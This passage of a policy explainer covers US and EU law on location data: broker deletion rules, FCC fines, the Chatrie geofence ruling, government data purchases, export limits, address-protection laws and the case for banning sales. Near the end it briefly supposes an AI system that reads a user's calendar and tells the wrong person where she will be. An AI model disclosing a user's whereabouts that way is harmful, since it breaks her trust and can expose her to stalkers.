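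The definition leaves two large gaps. A company can still sell a less precise location trail, although even that usually singles out one person. People-search brokers can also keep selling home addresses copied from property deeds, because those addresses do not come from a tracking technology. A location that an AI model infers from a photo might fall under the definition if it is precise enough, but the legislators were clearly thinking of phones.

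California lets its residents send one deletion request to every registered data broker. The state opened the system in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests in August. Brokers must check for new requests at least every 45 days and then have up to 45 days to act, so a deletion can take three months. A broker that ignores a request risks a fine of $200 a day. Residents can enter a phone's advertising ID as well as a name, since a broker may hold their location history only under that ID.

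The law exempts information from public records and does not require companies to delete data they collected from their own customers. Someone who has just left a violent partner may therefore get her phone's location history deleted but still find her address for sale. It is too early to say how well brokers are complying.

Mobile operators have their own regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). TV Technology's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Levy Fines* reports that the FCC fined them nearly $200 million for failing to protect customers' locations, including $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. AT&T and Verizon paid, then argued that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial before they could be fined.

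The Supreme Court rejected that argument 8–1 on 4 June 2026, but its reasoning favored the regulator less than the vote suggests. An FCC penalty order only states the agency's view, and a carrier need not pay right away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026). If a carrier refuses to pay, the government has to sue for the money, and the carrier can then have a jury trial. The FCC can still threaten fines, but the threat is weak. AT&T takes in roughly $120 billion a year, so $57 million is about four hours' revenue.

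### Police requests and government purchases

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided how the Constitution applies when police ask for data on every phone in an area. Police had no suspect in the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they got a "geofence" warrant, which made Google search its records for phones within 150 metres of the building. Google found 19 phones but did not name their users. It then supplied wider movements for nine of the phones and identified three people. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

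The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) holds that police carried out a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data, even though the data covered only two hours and he had turned on Google's tracking himself. Police will therefore normally need a valid warrant for such data. The Court did not decide whether the warrant in this case was valid, but Justice Jackson thought it was not, because it let officers choose whose movements to examine more closely. Officers first asked for more data on all 19 phones they had initially identified, and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. The records of three of those nine phones showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

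Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020, but it says it can no longer answer them because in July 2025, before the Supreme Court's ruling, it moved the location histories from its servers to users' own devices. No law required this change, which probably protects more people than the ruling does. The ruling still matters because many other apps keep locations. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them.

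*Chatrie* is about data that police demand. An agency that buys the data instead may avoid the warrant requirement. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) describes two protections that a purchase bypasses: the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and a 1986 law that bars communications providers from giving records to the police without legal process. Data brokers are usually not communications providers, so the 1986 law does not stop them from selling records to the police.

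The ruling makes it harder for the government to defend buying location data. The government has long argued that people give up their privacy when they share data with a company, but the Court refused to apply that reasoning to ordinary phone use. An agency can still argue that it forced nobody to hand over the data, a point the Court did not address.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. Three proposals were before it in 2026:

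| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Stop police and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get | The House passed a version in 2024; not law |
| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Ban federal purchases of Americans' data and require a warrant to search for Americans in foreign intelligence records | Not law |
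| Espaillat amendment to a 2027 spending bill | Stop the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Marshals and the ATF from spending that money on such data | A House committee adopted it in May; not law |

The amendment is narrower than its publicity suggests. Espaillat's *Amendment to the CJS Appropriations Bill* restricts only agencies funded by that bill, which leaves out ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Pentagon. It also covers only certain customer records and "illegitimately obtained information", so the FBI could presumably still buy an address from a public register. Nor would the amendment affect a multi-year contract that gives immigration officers access to CLEAR, a commercial platform with extensive personal information about millions of people. Campaigners wrote to two Senate committees about that contract in August 2026 (EPIC's *Close the Commercial Data Broker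 Loophole* (2026)).

The broader bills depend on the fight over renewing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let the government collect foreigners' communications abroad, including their messages with Americans. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Reformers want to make a ban on data purchases a condition of renewal.

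Supporters of renewing Section 702 without major reforms hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before Democrats take over Congress in January. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until next year. Reformers therefore have a better chance than before if the outgoing Congress does not act first.

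Nobody outside the agencies can say how much data a ban would remove. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a working group set up for the director of national intelligence once warned that no one in the intelligence agencies knew precisely what data they had bought. The director's office published its first report on such purchases in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to make federal police disclose their purchases too.

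### Transfer abroad

Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. A company may not sell these countries, or people and firms under their control, precise location data (accurate to within 1,000 metres) from more than 1,000 American devices. If the company sells such data to buyers in any other foreign country, the contract must forbid them to pass it on to those six.

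The 1,000-device threshold does not apply to more than 700 mapped areas around military and other government sites, where even one phone's location is covered. Critics objected in May 2026 that the list of areas omits sensitive sites. If a small base is omitted, data on a few hundred phones falls below the threshold but may cover everyone who works there. A 2024 statute partly fills this gap by forbidding data brokers to supply Americans' precise locations to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in any quantity. But it does not bind an app publisher that sells data it collected from its own users.

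Both rules rely on the seller knowing who the real customer is. A hostile service can buy through a company in a friendly country, and a contract that forbids resale works only if the buyer honors it. Central Command's reports of adversaries exploiting commercial location data came a year after the Justice Department's rule took effect. They do not prove that the rule failed, because the adversaries may have used older data or bought from brokers outside the United States.

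### Home addresses

After her son was murdered, Judge Salas campaigned for laws to hide judges' addresses. New Jersey's Daniel's Law of 2020 lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their families tell a company to stop disclosing their home address or phone number. The company must comply within ten business days or owe at least $1,000 for each violation. A 2022 federal law forbids data brokers from knowingly selling the home addresses of federal judges and their families, and requires other publishers to remove them within 72 hours of a written request.

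Penalties under the New Jersey law can reach millions of dollars. One company has sued more than 100 businesses on behalf of about 19,000 covered people, and a broker that had ignored all of them would owe at least $19 million. The businesses argue that the law violates free speech, and they appealed after a federal judge rejected that argument in 2024. Their argument is strongest when an address is newsworthy. But in 2025 New Jersey's highest court ruled that a reporter could not publish the exact address of a city's police director, though he could report that the man lived about two hours away.

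Neither law would have protected Melissa Hortman, a state legislator in Minnesota, or Amy Boyer. Most states offer stalking victims a substitute address to use in public records. This keeps a new address out of those records but does not remove an old one, and a friend or a delivery company may still reveal the new one. No study compares attacks on people with and without these protections. The New Jersey lawsuits suggest that many brokers did not comply at first.

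### Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. If a company uses AI to infer from a woman's holiday and street photos that she lives in Ghent, that inference is personal data, like a GPS reading from her phone, even if it is wrong. The company needs a legal ground for making the inference, must usually tell her about it, and must correct it if she shows it to be false. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that the stronger protection for sensitive data also covers information that reveals something sensitive indirectly. A location trail that reveals visits to a cancer clinic should therefore qualify.

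Inferred location is still easier to obtain lawfully than collected location. A separate EU law on electronic communications generally requires consent before an app or advertiser reads information from someone's phone. A company that analyses public photos reads nothing from the woman's phone, so instead of asking for consent it can claim a "legitimate interest" that outweighs hers. She could object only if she found out about the analysis.

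The EU's AI Act adds few limits on the use of location data. It bans building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and it limits live face recognition by police in public places. It classes some AI tools for police profiling as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. But it does not ban using a model to work out where a photo was taken or whose phone left a location trail. The act exempts national security and the military, and it places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The GDPR has a similar personal exemption, so a stalker who keeps his findings to himself may be subject only to criminal law.

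Ad auctions still broadcast Europeans' data despite the breadth of European law, mainly because firms rely on consent. When a commuter taps "accept" in a weather app, hundreds of firms treat that tap as permission. Belgium's data protection authority ruled in 2022 that the industry's standard system for recording such consent broke the GDPR, and it fined the trade body behind the system €250,000. The auctions continued during the legal dispute, and a Brussels court upheld the fine in 2025.

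Regulators also have trouble enforcing the law against brokers in other countries. European governments buy data from brokers too, and EU data protection law largely doesn't cover national security. *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies*, published by the think tank interface, recommends that oversight bodies regularly check why agencies use the data they have bought, inspect the logs and publish as much as they legally can.

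### Should selling precise location be illegal?

The first argument for a ban is that milder remedies fail. Removing names from location data does not work, because AI agents can often identify the person cheaply. Consent does not work well either, because people cannot weigh the risk from buyers they have never heard of. Uren also argues for a ban on security grounds, because foreign intelligence services can buy the same data as American police.

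Police have the most serious objection to banning the sale of location data. Under a ban, the Tucson officers looking for a cigarette thief could still have sought a warrant, but they would have had to guess which of hundreds of apps was on the thief's phone. Without a ban, they could use a broker that had already combined the apps' data. Some crimes would therefore go unsolved. But the Tucson case involved only thefts, and the same product lets any customer follow an innocent person, so a ban still seems worthwhile. For rarer and more serious cases, such as a child's kidnapping, a legislature could allow emergency access under a judge's supervision.

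A ban on precise location data would still allow most local advertising, which needs only the right town. This weakens the argument advertisers can make that location data pays for free apps. The ban would hurt companies that check whether someone who saw an ad later walked into the shop, because they need precise data. A ban on sales could also favour the largest companies, because Google can use data it collects itself while a small competitor has to buy it. The better response to that advantage is to limit collection too, rather than leave the market open.

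A ban on selling location data would hinder researchers, but the law can avoid this by exempting counts that are large enough to hide individuals. Researchers who used phone data during the Covid-19 pandemic to measure how much lockdowns reduced travel needed only counts of trips between areas. Reporters are harder to accommodate, because those in Germany and Belgium exposed the trade by getting samples from brokers, although an effective ban would leave less to expose.

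On balance the arguments favour a ban, but its effect would depend on the wording. The Kochava order covers licensing, transferring and sharing as well as selling. A law that banned only sales for money would let a vendor keep the records and charge customers to search them, which is roughly what Webloc's customers pay for. Nobody seems to have measured whether the state bans have reduced the supply of location data. A regulator could find out fairly cheaply by obtaining samples from brokers every few months and counting the phones that are in Maryland, Oregon or Virginia overnight.

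### What a sales ban cannot reach

Criminals already have the millions of coordinates stolen from Gravy Analytics. The hacker broke the law to get them, and another law against selling such coordinates would not recover the stolen ones.

A ban on data sales does not cover photos either, because people post them for free and a model can estimate the location without buying any data. The limits on this use are what the chatbot refuses to do and what the owner leaves out of the picture. The ban also does not apply when an assistant reads its user's calendar with her permission and tells the wrong person where she will be, because no one buys or sells the data.

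Governments often don't need to buy data from brokers. Mali's intelligence service, for example, takes records directly from the mobile networks. Even well-meaning public bodies disclose people's addresses, as a Pennsylvania county court did with its protection orders. A court could stop doing this immediately, without a new law on data brokers.
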